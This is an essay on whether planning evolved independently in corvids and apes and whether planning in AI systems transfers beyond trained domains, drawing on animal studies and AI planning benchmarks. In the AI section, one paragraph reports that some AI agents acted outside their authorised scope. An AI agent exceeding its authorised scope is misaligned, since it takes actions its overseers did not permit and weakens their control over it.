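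"The Mentality of Crows" appeared in 2004, two years before the first ape tool-saving experiment and three years before the jays' breakfast study, so Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton had little direct evidence of planning. They warned that a jay might store food because it is hungry now, without any idea that it will be hungry later. Their best evidence concerned protection against thieves. In an experiment they had published in 2001, scrub-jays hid food either alone or in front of another jay, and later recovered it alone. Jays that had stolen food before moved their caches, but only if another bird had watched them hide the food. Jays that had never stolen did not move their caches.

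Conditions at recovery were the same in both cases, so the birds must have remembered whether they had been watched. Hunger does not explain the difference either. But stealing might trigger an evolved tendency to move food that others have seen, and a jay could do this without expecting a theft.

Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, accept the resemblance between corvids and apes as a working hypothesis but doubt that "convergence" is the right word for it. Strictly, convergence means evolving a similar result from different starting materials, as insects and birds did with wings. Biologists call it parallel evolution when similar results evolve separately from the same inherited structure, as when birds and bats each evolved wings from the forelimbs they inherited from a wingless common ancestor.

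Osvath and colleagues think that complex cognition in corvids and apes is like the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately from forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor. Corvids and apes both inherited a hippocampus, which supports memory, navigation and foresight. Even bony fish have one. They also both inherited basal ganglia and a cerebellum, which help control movement and which researchers have linked to planning and decision-making in people.

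Planning should evolve often in other lineages if similar problems produce it whatever traits a lineage starts with. But if planning requires brain structures that evolved only once, animals without those structures might face the same problems indefinitely and never plan. Corvids and apes both have the structures, so comparing the two cannot show whether planning would evolve in animals that lack them.

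Whether a case counts as parallel or convergent evolution also depends on the level of detail at which the trait is compared. Birds and bats both fly with their forelimbs but use the bones differently, so their wings can look like parallel evolution at the level of the limb and convergent evolution at the level of the bones.

### Whether corvids and apes plan alike

The main evidence that corvids and apes plan alike is their similar success at saving tools and tokens, but different mechanisms can produce similar scores. For example, apes might save a tool because they expect to use it later, while ravens might store it as if it were food.

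Corvids and apes might both rely on associative learning, which is consistent with Lind's simulations. They could then have inherited this ability from their common ancestor, and planning would not need to have evolved separately in each lineage.

Some evidence suggests that corvids and primates share a flexibility beyond ordinary associative learning, which pigeons seem to lack. Emery and Clayton describe experiments in which an animal learns which of two options brings a reward, then gets a series of new pairs. It can solve every pair by repeating a choice that worked and switching after one that did not. Jays, rooks and jackdaws learn this rule, as monkeys and apes do, whereas pigeons seem to learn each pair from the beginning. But an animal following the rule only has to remember the result of its last choice, so the experiments provide little evidence about foresight.

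Osvath and colleagues recommend comparing how a skill develops in two species to find out whether they use the same mechanism. If young ravens and apes went through the same steps in developing the ability to save tools, they would probably be building it from the same inherited structures. Different steps would suggest convergence in the strict sense.

The psychologist Jean Piaget described six stages through which infants progress from reflexes to mental representation. The birds and mammals that researchers have tested typically go through these stages in the same order, though some never reach the later ones. The order matters more than the speed of development. Gorillas, for instance, initially develop faster than human infants but take longer to succeed at difficult tasks such as tool use. The shared order is consistent with parallel evolution, but the stages are too broad to show how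 an animal comes to prepare for a future need.

### What the common ancestor could do

In *Researchers show conscious processes in birds' brains for the first time* (2020), the neurobiologist Andreas Nieder says the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived 320 million years ago. Osvath and colleagues averaged the studies available in early 2014 and got 296 million. The exact date does not affect the argument, which requires only that the ancestor could not plan.

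Fossils do not preserve planning, so researchers have to infer the ancestor's abilities from its living descendants. A simple method is to count how many times planning must have appeared or disappeared. Squirrel monkeys have passed tests that require an animal to provide for a need it does not currently have, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail them. The table combines these results with the assumption that corvids and apes plan.

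| Could the common ancestor plan? | Changes needed to explain the living species | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | One early origin, then losses in rats and in macaques | 3 |
| No | Origins in corvids and in the ancestor of monkeys and apes, then a loss in macaques | 3 |

The two histories require the same number of changes. This tie depends on the squirrel monkeys, because without them separate origins in corvids and apes would need only two changes. Firm evidence that another lineage, such as pigeons, cannot plan would also break the tie in favour of separate origins. But the failures in rats and macaques may be due to the tests, and the count assumes that an animal is as likely to gain planning as to lose it. The idea that the ancestor could not plan is therefore plausible but far from proven.

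The common ancestor of corvids and apes may have had part of the ability to plan. It very probably had associative learning and a hippocampus, and it may have used the hippocampus to find its way to places it could not see. Corvids and apes would then have extended an inherited ability to represent other places so that they could also represent future times. Planning would still have evolved twice, but each lineage would have had much less to add, so the two origins would not show that planning evolves easily in animals that lack these precursors.

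Nieder and his colleagues have studied conscious perception in crows. He discusses whether it arose in the common ancestor of crows and primates and persisted in both lineages, or evolved separately in each. A similar ability in living crows and primates is compatible with either history.

### What a fairer count would need

Researchers compare corvids with apes because both have impressed them. Lineages that faced the same problems without evolving planning attract less attention, which makes any link between those problems and planning look stronger than it is. In *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2024) propose looking beyond well-known examples such as crows, octopuses and honeybees to broader groups of animals.

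Suppose that 40 separate lineages exist, that 20 of them depend on unpredictable food, and that planning has evolved in only two, both among those 20. These numbers are invented. If unpredictable food made no difference, the chance that both planning lineages would happen to fall in that group is

(20/40) × (19/39) ≈ 0.24

A coincidence would therefore be quite likely, even in a complete and accurate count. With five planning lineages, all in the same group, the chance of a coincidence would fall to about 0.02. Two origins are too few for us to identify what caused them.

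Researchers have counted some traits, such as innovation, more widely. Lefebvre reviews more than 2,300 reports of birds finding new foods or new ways to get them, spread over 362 genera. Ravens and crows have by far the highest rate, even after correcting for how much each group is studied. Gulls, herons, woodpeckers, hornbills and birds of prey also score highly. In primates, high rates seem to have evolved three or four times, in great apes, in capuchins, and in baboons and macaques. Many of these groups would be good candidates for planning tests, because finding that a lineage innovates often but cannot plan would be as informative as finding that it can.

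Parrots are an obvious group to include, since they have large brains and do not rely on stored food. But success in parrots would not necessarily mean that planning had evolved a third time, because parrots and corvids might have inherited it from the same ancestor. Osvath and colleagues date the two groups' last common ancestor to about 96 million years ago, much later than the split between birds and mammals. The parrots' chance scores on the general test battery are not clear evidence that they cannot plan, because that battery did not test planning.

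Monkeys are a useful comparison because they are much more closely related to apes than corvids are. If macaques cannot save tools, as their failures suggest, then a primate brain and a fruit diet are not enough to produce planning. A count of apes alone would not show this.

In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) tested another large-brained mammal. They presented 12 elephants in Thailand with a vertical tube that forked into two openings at the bottom. An experimenter dropped a piece of food into the top, and it could come out of either opening. Each elephant had to position its trunk before the drop, so it could prepare for both outcomes only by covering both openings.

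Each elephant had about 180 trials alone and 180 with a partner, and one pair had more. Eight elephants covered both openings at least once, but only Nammei did so fairly consistently, and she first did it after 205 trials. In her 192 solo trials from then on, she covered both openings 89 times and got the food 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Hope and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the elephants planned for two outcomes, and think it more likely that Nammei learned by trial and error.

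Nammei's habits may have helped her. She naturally curled her trunk into a scoop, so she only had to move the tip from one opening to the other to put the scoop under the first. The task was also awkward for an elephant, and food that fell into the scoop often slipped out. The other elephants might have understood the problem but settled for half the apple, since getting twelve small pieces instead of six may mean little to an animal that can need 250 kilograms of food a day.

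It would also be a mistake to count this result as a failure by elephants to plan, because an animal can save a tool for one expected task without being able to prepare for two incompatible outcomes. Apes have found preparing for two outcomes difficult too. In the first study with the forked tube, none of the eight chimpanzees and orangutans covered both openings on the first trial, whereas four-year-old children did so immediately. Hope and colleagues cite unpublished work by Warren and others in which 4 of 21 chimpanzees covered both openings on their first trial, and three chimpanzees did so on all 18 trials. Testing more apes thus revealed some that succeeded on the first trial, and testing more elephants might do the same.

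The forked tube is hard to use as a common test for all these lineages because an ape can use two hands, while an elephant has one trunk and a raven could not cover both openings with its beak. A fair count would need tasks that require the same foresight but suit each animal's body. Researchers would also have to choose species by how they live, before knowing how well they perform.

### What comparisons of brains add

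Emery and Clayton note that a crow's brain is much larger than its body size would predict, and that in relative terms it is about the size of a chimpanzee's. A common way to make such comparisons is the encephalisation quotient:

EQ = brain mass / expected brain mass, where expected brain mass = k × (body mass)ᵃ

The constants k and a come from fitting a line to many species, so the method works only if one line suits all the animals being compared. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, shows that one line does not suit them all. When he fitted a single line to insect-eating mammals, monkeys and apes together, the monkeys and apes with the largest brains lay below it and the insect-eaters with the smallest brains lay above it. If one line distorts comparisons among mammals, a crow and a chimpanzee with similar quotients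 may have little else in common.

Neuron count is a more direct measure than brain size. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and his colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes corvids, pack neurons much more tightly than primates do. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of the bird forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex and related areas. A brown capuchin monkey has a brain more than three times as heavy but only about 1.1 billion neurons in its cortex.

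Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that corvids and primates perform similarly on many tasks because their neural densities are similar. In their theory, an animal with more densely packed neurons can store more information and pass it between memory, learning and attention more quickly, which improves many abilities at once. If so, planning is more likely to be a general ability than a set of separate ones. However, capuchins mostly failed at delayed exchange and ravens mostly succeeded, though they have similar numbers of neurons. The number of neurons may therefore limit what an animal can do without explaining why some animals plan and others do not.

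Osvath and colleagues relied partly on an older hypothesis that circuits in the bird forebrain and the mammalian neocortex descend from the same circuits in the common ancestor. Two papers published in *Science* in February 2025 bear on this hypothesis. In one, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and her colleagues traced how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice, and found that neurons with corresponding roles form at different times and in different parts of the developing brain. This counts against the older hypothesis and suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately.

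Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues compared cell types in the forebrains of chickens, mice and reptiles. The animals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other cells. They also shared the excitatory neurons of the hippocampal region, but those elsewhere in the pallium had diverged. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have inherited much of the hippocampus from a common ancestor and evolved other circuits separately. This fits the parallel evolution that Osvath and colleagues propose if planning depends mainly on the hippocampus, but strict convergence is more likely if planning depends mainly on the rest of the forebrain.

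Both studies used chickens, and researchers do not credit chickens with the planning they see in ravens. So the features that chickens share with mice may be necessary for planning, but they cannot be sufficient.

A study of crows in *Science* in October 2026 examined a much simpler kind of decision. According to The Tribune's *Scientists discover crows can make decisions twice as fast as humans*, Philipp Schmidbauer and Nieder trained two carrion crows to judge whether most of the dots on a screen were moving left or right. The crows pecked their answer after an average of 235 milliseconds, about half the time people and monkeys take in comparable tasks. The researchers recorded neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, which plays a role like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. Activity there rose as the evidence accumulated, until it reached the level at which the bird made its choice,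 much as it does in primates.

In Live Science's *Crows may make lightning-fast decisions, sometimes twice as fast as humans*, Nieder suggests that similar solutions to the same problem may have evolved independently. That is possible, but we cannot tell from similar activity in adult brains whether two lineages inherited a process or evolved it separately. The study also involved only two crows, and a bird can decide which way dots are moving without representing the future.

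| Evidence | Supports shared ancestry or convergence? |
|---|---|
| Large brains relative to body size | Neither, because the comparison depends on the baseline |
| Similar numbers of forebrain neurons in ravens and capuchins | Convergence in the number of neurons |
| Sensory circuits that develop differently in chicks and mice | Convergence in the circuits |
| Similar hippocampal cells in chickens and mice | Shared ancestry of the hippocampus |
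| Similar decision signals in crows and primates | Neither on its own |

None of this evidence concerns planning directly. To connect it with planning, researchers would have to record a raven's brain activity while the bird chose a tool for later use, and compare it with that of a primate doing the same.

### Evolving twice is different from being general

Even if there were no doubt that corvids and apes evolved planning separately, this would be evidence only about how readily planning evolves in animals that already have the necessary brain structures. It would not show how many kinds of problem either animal can plan for.

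How many times foresight evolved does not determine how general it is. Convergent traits can be highly specialised. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately, and both use it for similar tasks, such as finding prey in the dark or in murky water. Foresight could likewise have evolved twice and be narrow both times, serving food storage in jays and tool use in apes. Alternatively, both lineages could have inherited a general ability to plan from a common ancestor.

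The comparison gives some indirect support to the idea of general planning. Ravens and apes have different natural habits, yet both can save a tool and a token. The ravens might succeed because they readily cache things, and the apes because they are familiar with tools, but a single general ability in each species would explain both tasks without a separate explanation for each animal. This support comes from the unnatural tasks, not from how long ago the lineages separated. It is also limited because researchers modelled the raven experiments on the ape experiments, so both suit an animal that likes to pick up objects and carry them away.

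Coombs and Trestman propose that lineages with complex cognition followed very similar evolutionary paths, through successive transitions to greater complexity. If they are right, this would help explain why corvids and apes resemble each other, but researchers would still have to test whether the planning ability that evolved this way is general rather than specialised.

### Why a general ability might evolve

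The argument from similar conditions holds only if corvids and apes share a condition that favours a general ability over a specialised one. Researchers have proposed several such conditions.

Unpredictable food is a good candidate for explaining the resemblance, because specialised abilities can evolve only for problems that recur. Lefebvre notes a further argument that food scattered unpredictably in space and time should favour social and ecological intelligence together, since it affects both where animals search and how they compete. Such selection would favour several abilities at once instead of a separate module for each. The explanation fits apes that depend on ripe fruit, although fruit-eating monkeys in Panama took routes no more efficient than those of smaller-brained mammals. It fits corvids with varied diets better than those that survive the winter on one regular harvest.

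Social life also presents changing problems, because animals respond to each other. The social intelligence hypothesis is that intelligence evolved mainly to handle such problems, for example by keeping track of allies and rivals. A jay that hides food has to deal with thieves, and a thief has to remember where other birds hid their food. Emery and Clayton describe a comparison in which group-living pinyon jays remembered another bird's caches after two days, while territorial nutcrackers did not remember them even after one. But semi-territorial scrub-jays also remember other birds' caches very accurately, so living in large groups cannot be the whole explanation. Social life could also produce an ability that works only for dealing with other animals, so the hypothesis is incomplete without a reason why the ability would extend to tools or food.

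The analysis of 62 primate species, in which five kinds of behaviour varied together, counts against simple versions of both explanations. Lefebvre reports that Simon Reader and his colleagues also compared the range of foods each species ate, how much fruit it ate and how large its groups were. These three measures clustered together, separately from the five kinds of behaviour. If fruit or group size had been the main cause of general ability, one would expect a closer connection between these measures and the behaviours. Either could still have contributed, because diet and group size today may differ from those under which the abilities evolved.

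Innovation might favour general abilities, because an animal that moves into a new habitat or tries a new food meets problems its ancestors never faced. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that birds and mammals with larger brains for their body size survive better in new environments. Ravens live in deserts, cold northern regions, the high Himalayas and large cities, and other innovative animals also occupy a wide range of habitats, which fits this explanation.

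However, cause and effect are hard to separate here. Ravens may have become flexible because they kept meeting new environments, or they may have spread into new environments because they were already flexible. Behaviour can also change the course of evolution. Osvath and colleagues cite evidence that New Caledonian crows evolved straight bills and wide binocular vision after they began to use tools. They also point out that a flexible animal can solve problems that would otherwise have exerted selection on it, which makes it hard to reconstruct the conditions that first made it flexible.

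Cultural learning is another possible explanation. If young animals can learn useful skills from others, selection may favour better learning and memory in general, since these help with any skill the group has discovered. Cantlon and Piantadosi discuss this mainly as an explanation of human intelligence. The explanation fits apes better than corvids. Among primates, researchers have reported social learning about as often as innovation. For birds, Lefebvre counts fewer than 100 reports of social learning about food in the wild, compared with more than 2,300 innovations. Social learning in birds may be difficult to observe, but there is little evidence so far that culture produced foresight in both lineages.

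These explanations are compatible, and apes and corvids may have become flexible for different reasons. If so, planning might have evolved twice, from different causes. Brain size accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in technical innovation between families of birds in Lefebvre's review, and for 13 to 18 per cent of the variation in cognitive measures between primates. Knowing exactly why some animals evolved large brains would therefore explain only a small part of why some are so flexible.

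### Rozin's proposal and food caching

In 1976 the psychologist Paul Rozin argued that specialised abilities become general, and intelligence grows, when other parts of the mind gain access to them. At first an ability works only for the problem that shaped it, because no other system can use it. It can serve other purposes if the brain gains new connections or if an individual learns to use it in a new way.

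Rozin used reading as an example. Anyone who speaks English can tell "bat" from "pat", so the brain must distinguish the first sounds of the two words. A child learning an alphabet has to become aware of those sounds and connect them with letters, which is much harder. The child can already separate the sounds but has to gain access to that ability for a new task.

In corvids, general planning could have started with caching. A bird that evolved to store food for a later shortage would already be able to connect what it does now with what it will need. If other cognitive systems gained access to this ability, the bird could apply it to a stone or a bottle cap. Specialised and general planning would then be earlier and later stages of the same ability.

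The proposal works only if food caching involves planning. If jays store food by compensatory caching, or repeat what worked when they recovered earlier caches, there is no foresight for other systems to use. Caching might still have provided useful abilities, such as an excellent memory for places. Emery and Clayton note that young magpies begin to cache at around the same age as they come to understand that hidden objects still exist. Any animal that saves a tool out of sight also needs that understanding.

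Evidence from living corvids suggests that access is incomplete. Scrub-jays use what they know about thieves when they decide where to move their food. This extends the information that caching can draw on, but Rozin's proposal requires that the ability also serve purposes other than caching. The nutcrackers that did not learn to avoid their own cache sites seem unable to use the ability for at least one such purpose. Ravens that save tools may be using it for a new purpose, or they may be treating a tool as another thing to cache.

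If caching was the starting point, a young raven should be able to provide for a future food shortage before it can save a tool. A bird that had no chance to cache while growing up might also be slower to save tools. Neither result would be conclusive, because young birds may be more interested in food than in tools, but the opposite order of development would be hard to reconcile with the proposal.

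Even studying jackdaws may not settle whether planning requires caching. Selvino de Kort and Clayton concluded in 2006 that the common ancestor of corvids probably cached to a moderate extent, so jackdaws could have lost the habit and kept an ability that first evolved for caching. Parrots would provide a clearer test if their ancestors never cached. If parrots can plan, then a bird can evolve planning without starting from caching, unless parrots and corvids both inherited the ability.

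Apes do not store food, so if they plan, their foresight would need a different starting point, such as travelling to distant fruit or carrying tools to a termite nest. Rozin's process could then have produced similar planning in corvids and apes from different specialised abilities. Each group might still find it easiest to plan for the kind of problem its ancestors started with.

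## Whether planning in AI systems extends beyond trained domains

Some arguments about AI resemble Rozin's proposal. If an ability that evolved for one purpose can come to serve others, an AI system that learns to plan in some domains might also plan in domains outside its training. The argument has three steps:

1. In some animals, planning that natural selection favoured for certain tasks came to serve others.
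2. Training an AI system resembles natural selection.
3. Planning that an AI system learns in some domains will therefore serve it in others.

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) contrasts building capable AI by training a system specifically for each task with building a system that can do new tasks with little or no training on them, because it generalises from earlier experience. The third step of the argument predicts generalisation, but a system trained separately for hundreds of tasks could look as versatile as one that generalises.

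Evidence from animals gives the first step limited support. Ravens have saved both a tool and a token for later use, but the two tasks were alike, and the birds may have chosen these objects because they had learned to value them. Humans are a better example, since people plan space missions and their ancestors did not, but they are only one species.

Training resembles selection in that both preserve changes that improve performance without anyone having to design the mechanism. But a jay's ancestors faced a fairly small set of recurring problems, whereas a large language model learns from text about cooking, chess, law, travel and much else. Such variety should favour general abilities, as unpredictable conditions may do in animals. It also makes generalisation harder to demonstrate, because a task that looks new may resemble something in the training data. Researchers cannot easily check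 all of that data, though they can know nearly everything a hand-raised raven has done with a stone.

Artificial networks also have no brain tissue to supply with energy, which removes one reason to expect specialised abilities. Their capacity is limited, however, and training on one task can make them worse at another. The analogy with animals therefore makes general planning in AI plausible, but tests of AI systems are much better evidence.

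### Planning skill, goals and initiative

Broad agency in an AI system can mean that its planning skill transfers to new domains, that its goals are wide in scope, or that it acts without being asked. These can occur separately. A raven may plan in unfamiliar tasks but only for food, which would fit Premack's claim that an animal's competence serves a single goal. An AI system might plan journeys, experiments and software projects equally well, but only when someone tells it to. A simple reminder program acts without being asked each time but cannot plan.

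In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. These reports are mainly evidence about whether AI agents act without being asked. They do not show that the agents had broad goals, because an agent can exceed its authority while pursuing a narrow task it was given. They also do not show that planning learned in one domain works in another.

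In most experiments on transfer, researchers give the system a goal and measure whether it succeeds. The results therefore measure planning skill and provide little evidence about what a system would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

### Planning problems from unfamiliar domains

The most direct tests use planning problems written in a formal language called PDDL. A PDDL domain specifies which actions are possible, what each action requires and what it changes. One domain might involve stacking blocks and another delivering parcels. These domains are narrower than food storage or navigation, so a system that transfers its planning ability from one to another may have generalised only a little.

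*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a small language model trained on 40,000 examples from ten domains. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, so it had evidently learned more than a list of answers. But in two domains it had never seen, none of its plans were valid.

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that predicts the result of an action. A prediction counted as successful if the correct result was among the system's five best guesses. The system succeeded 99.7% of the time on problems it had seen in training and 54.6% of the time on new problems from a familiar domain. On unfamiliar domains the figure fell to 6.6%, only 2.7 percentage points above chance. The system had learned fine distinctions among the actions of one domain, which helped little with the actions of another.

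*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports much better results for a third system, a language model that learns to choose which of 21 specialised agents should work next on a planning problem. The model was trained on seven domains and tested on four others. Its success rate was within about five percentage points of its usual rate on one group of domains and within about eight points on another. Choosing the next agent may transfer well because many planning problems go wrong in similar ways across domains. The model could therefore be good at choosing agents without being able to construct a plan itself.

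The orchestrator's largest drops came in domains with unfamiliar vocabulary, including "mystery blocksworld", a block-stacking puzzle in which unrelated words replace the usual names. The new names don't change the problem's structure, so a system that relied only on structure should do equally well. The drop suggests that it relied partly on familiar words.

The first study shows that success on new problems from a familiar domain can be a very poor guide to success elsewhere. Experiments that gave jays new foods and delays but tested only caching are likewise weak evidence that the birds can plan in other domains. The total failure in the first study does not show that larger systems would also fail, because its model had 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) and leading language models are far larger.

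### Whether training in mathematics improves planning

Another way to study transfer is to train a language model in one subject and test it in others. Two common training methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own solutions and gets a reward for correct answers.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 existing models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning improved its performance in several other areas, while supervised fine-tuning often made it worse at tasks such as answering questions in conversation.

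To measure transfer, they compared the average relative improvement in other subjects with that in mathematics:

transferability = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere / average relative gain in mathematics)

The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on this index for reasoning tasks outside mathematics. But most of that came from ACPBench, a test of reasoning about actions and plans, on which its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ACPBench score of 54.3% for the same original model. Replacing 10.7% with that figure lowers the index to about 14. Differences in how the two groups prompted the model or marked its answers could explain the discrepancy. The model improved at planning with either starting score, but the first study probably overstates the gain.

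Cheng and colleagues also trained a second model, Gemma-3-12B, on the same mathematics problems. The table shows both models' percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
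| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Training in mathematics made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. The two models ended with almost the same planning score. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so it may have had less to gain on the planning test, but this would not explain why it got worse or why only Gemma improved at using tools.

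Training on logic puzzles can also improve a model's performance in mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model trained on such puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. With 32 attempts at each problem, the share of a set of hard mathematics problems it solved rose from 16% to 36%, although this training included no mathematics. The text it was first trained on almost certainly included a lot of mathematics, so the puzzles may have helped it use what it had already learned.

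*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this interpretation. In that study, a model trained on conversations without reference answers scored 79.2% on MATH500, compared with 79.8% for a model trained on mathematics and 71.6% for the original model. Training on conversations helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, so much of the improvement probably comes from better use of existing abilities. However, transfer is not always symmetrical. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that training a model to pick the best of several mathematical solutions also helped it pick good code, while training it to pick code helped little with mathematics.

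Cheng and colleagues suggest that a language model first selects a strategy, such as exhaustive search, and then carries it out. In their account, reinforcement learning makes the strategies that earned rewards more likely. Performance on another task then improves if that task needs the same strategies, and gets worse if it needs ones that the training has suppressed.

They tested part of this account by comparing 16 answers from the original Qwen model with 16 from the trained one on each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to that question. Some of these strategies may have been new to the model, though others might have appeared in a larger sample of the original model's answers.

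A model that plans better after training in mathematics may already have been able to plan and simply become more likely to do so. Improved scores alone therefore don't show that it learned to plan from mathematics. Rozin proposed a similar mechanism for animals.

### How task length varies between domains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares domains by how long a task a system can complete. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. METR models the chance of success as

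P(success) = 1 / {1 + exp[−β(log₂h − log₂t)]}

Here h is the system's time horizon, t is how long the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, roughly its average on METR's software tasks, a system with a 100-minute horizon would complete 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found large differences in AI systems' horizons between domains, which would not be expected if the systems had one general ability that worked equally well everywhere. The best systems at the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons were growing at similar rates in both groups, but self-driving improved more slowly. In a note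 on the limitations of this work, one of its main researchers at METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A system can plan well and still fail a task for another reason, so these differences do not show that planning is specific to software. In an early computer-use test, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. The gibbons that struggled to pick up sticks had a similar problem.

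*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer test of computer use, similarly reports that the time a person needs for a task does not fully predict whether an AI agent will succeed at it. Short, routine tasks can still be hard for agents if they require precise timing or close attention to the screen. Long tasks therefore do not necessarily require the most planning, and an agent may fail a short one for reasons unrelated to planning.

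Software results also cover a limited range. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The best systems have improved so much that since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that a system can organise many steps in well-specified technical work, but weaker evidence that it can do so elsewhere.

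The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Like a g factor, a single index cannot show whether one general ability explains the scores. Developers train each new model on many subjects at once, so separate skills can improve together even if none transfers to the others. Experiments that train a model in one subject are more informative, and scores in other subjects have risen in some of these experiments and fallen in others.

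### Unfamiliar games and tests from animal research

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to the transfer tests that researchers have given animals. Its game-like environments have no instructions, so a player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then work out how to win. Humans can solve all the environments.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way. The same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing context, the information available to a model as it works.

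These scores are strong evidence that AI systems can act effectively in environments they have not seen before, rather than only repeat solutions to familiar problems. But the games share a format, and after March developers could have trained their models on similar ones. An environment can be new to a system even if its type is familiar, much like the unfamiliar tools in the New Caledonian crow study.

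The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows how much a result can depend on the test. The model was the same, so the difference came from how the surrounding software handled information. A system that loses track of what it has discovered may fail even if it could have planned with that information. Comparative psychologists face a similar problem when an animal fails because it has forgotten the apparatus.

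Researchers have also built tests for AI directly from animal experiments. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual arena in which a person or an AI agent looks for rewards among walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes. It comes with 900 tasks on spatial reasoning, working memory, numbers and tool use. The first version kept these tasks hidden from developers so that they could not train agents on the test. In a typical experiment on hidden objects, the agent cannot move while a reward drops behind a wall, and then has to find it.

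Some of these experiments were too difficult for the best AI systems in 2023, but that result is weak evidence about systems in 2026. The arena also includes rewards that decay or ripen, which researchers could use to recreate the choice between worms and peanuts that scrub-jays faced. A version of the New Caledonian crows' tool-choice test would be useful too.

An agent can also resemble an animal without showing any transfer. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an agent that collects rewards from two patches. The longer it stays in a patch, the less it gets at each step, but leaving costs travel time. The best time to leave is the number of steps, n, that gives the highest average reward:

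average reward = Σ 30e^(−0.01i) / (x + n), for i from 1 to n

Here x is the number of steps between patches. The agent should stay in a patch for about 42 steps if the patches are 10 steps apart, and for about 78 if they are 40 steps apart, because travelling between them takes longer.

The researchers compared two agents that learned only from the results of their actions with a third that also learned a world model, a way of predicting how its surroundings would change. The third agent practised on imagined sequences 15 steps long, and its choices came close to the best strategy. But the researchers had trained it on the same task they tested it on, using four maps that differed only in the distance between patches. An agent's ability to predict outcomes can therefore help it plan but still be limited to one kind of problem. Testing the agent on a different task, such as storing rewards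 for later, would show more about how general its ability is.

### The case for specialised AI

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that general ability is the wrong goal for AI. They draw on biology, where an organism that becomes better suited to one niche often does worse in others, so selection tends to favour specialists. They expect similar pressures on AI, because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks will usually lose to one that concentrates on a single task. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes because its developers designed it for that problem.

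They also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. But real planning problems are a tiny part of all possible problems and have much in common. For example, booking a journey and organising an experiment both require actions in a certain order. A system could use this shared structure without being good at every possible problem.

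Their argument about planning itself is stronger. In the worst case, even simple kinds of planning problem quickly become too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. A specialised planner can avoid some of this difficulty by using facts about its domain, such as which routes are never worth considering. General planning is therefore likely to need more computation, even in systems that have no brain tissue to supply with energy. But a general planner could learn such facts when it needs them, as people do when they start a new job.

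Goldfeder and colleagues note that many large models send different inputs to different parts of the network, and they treat this as specialisation inside an apparently general system. They may be right about how the system is built, but a system made of specialised parts can still plan in many domains. Whether it can plan in a new domain depends on whether it can combine those parts in ways its training did not require.

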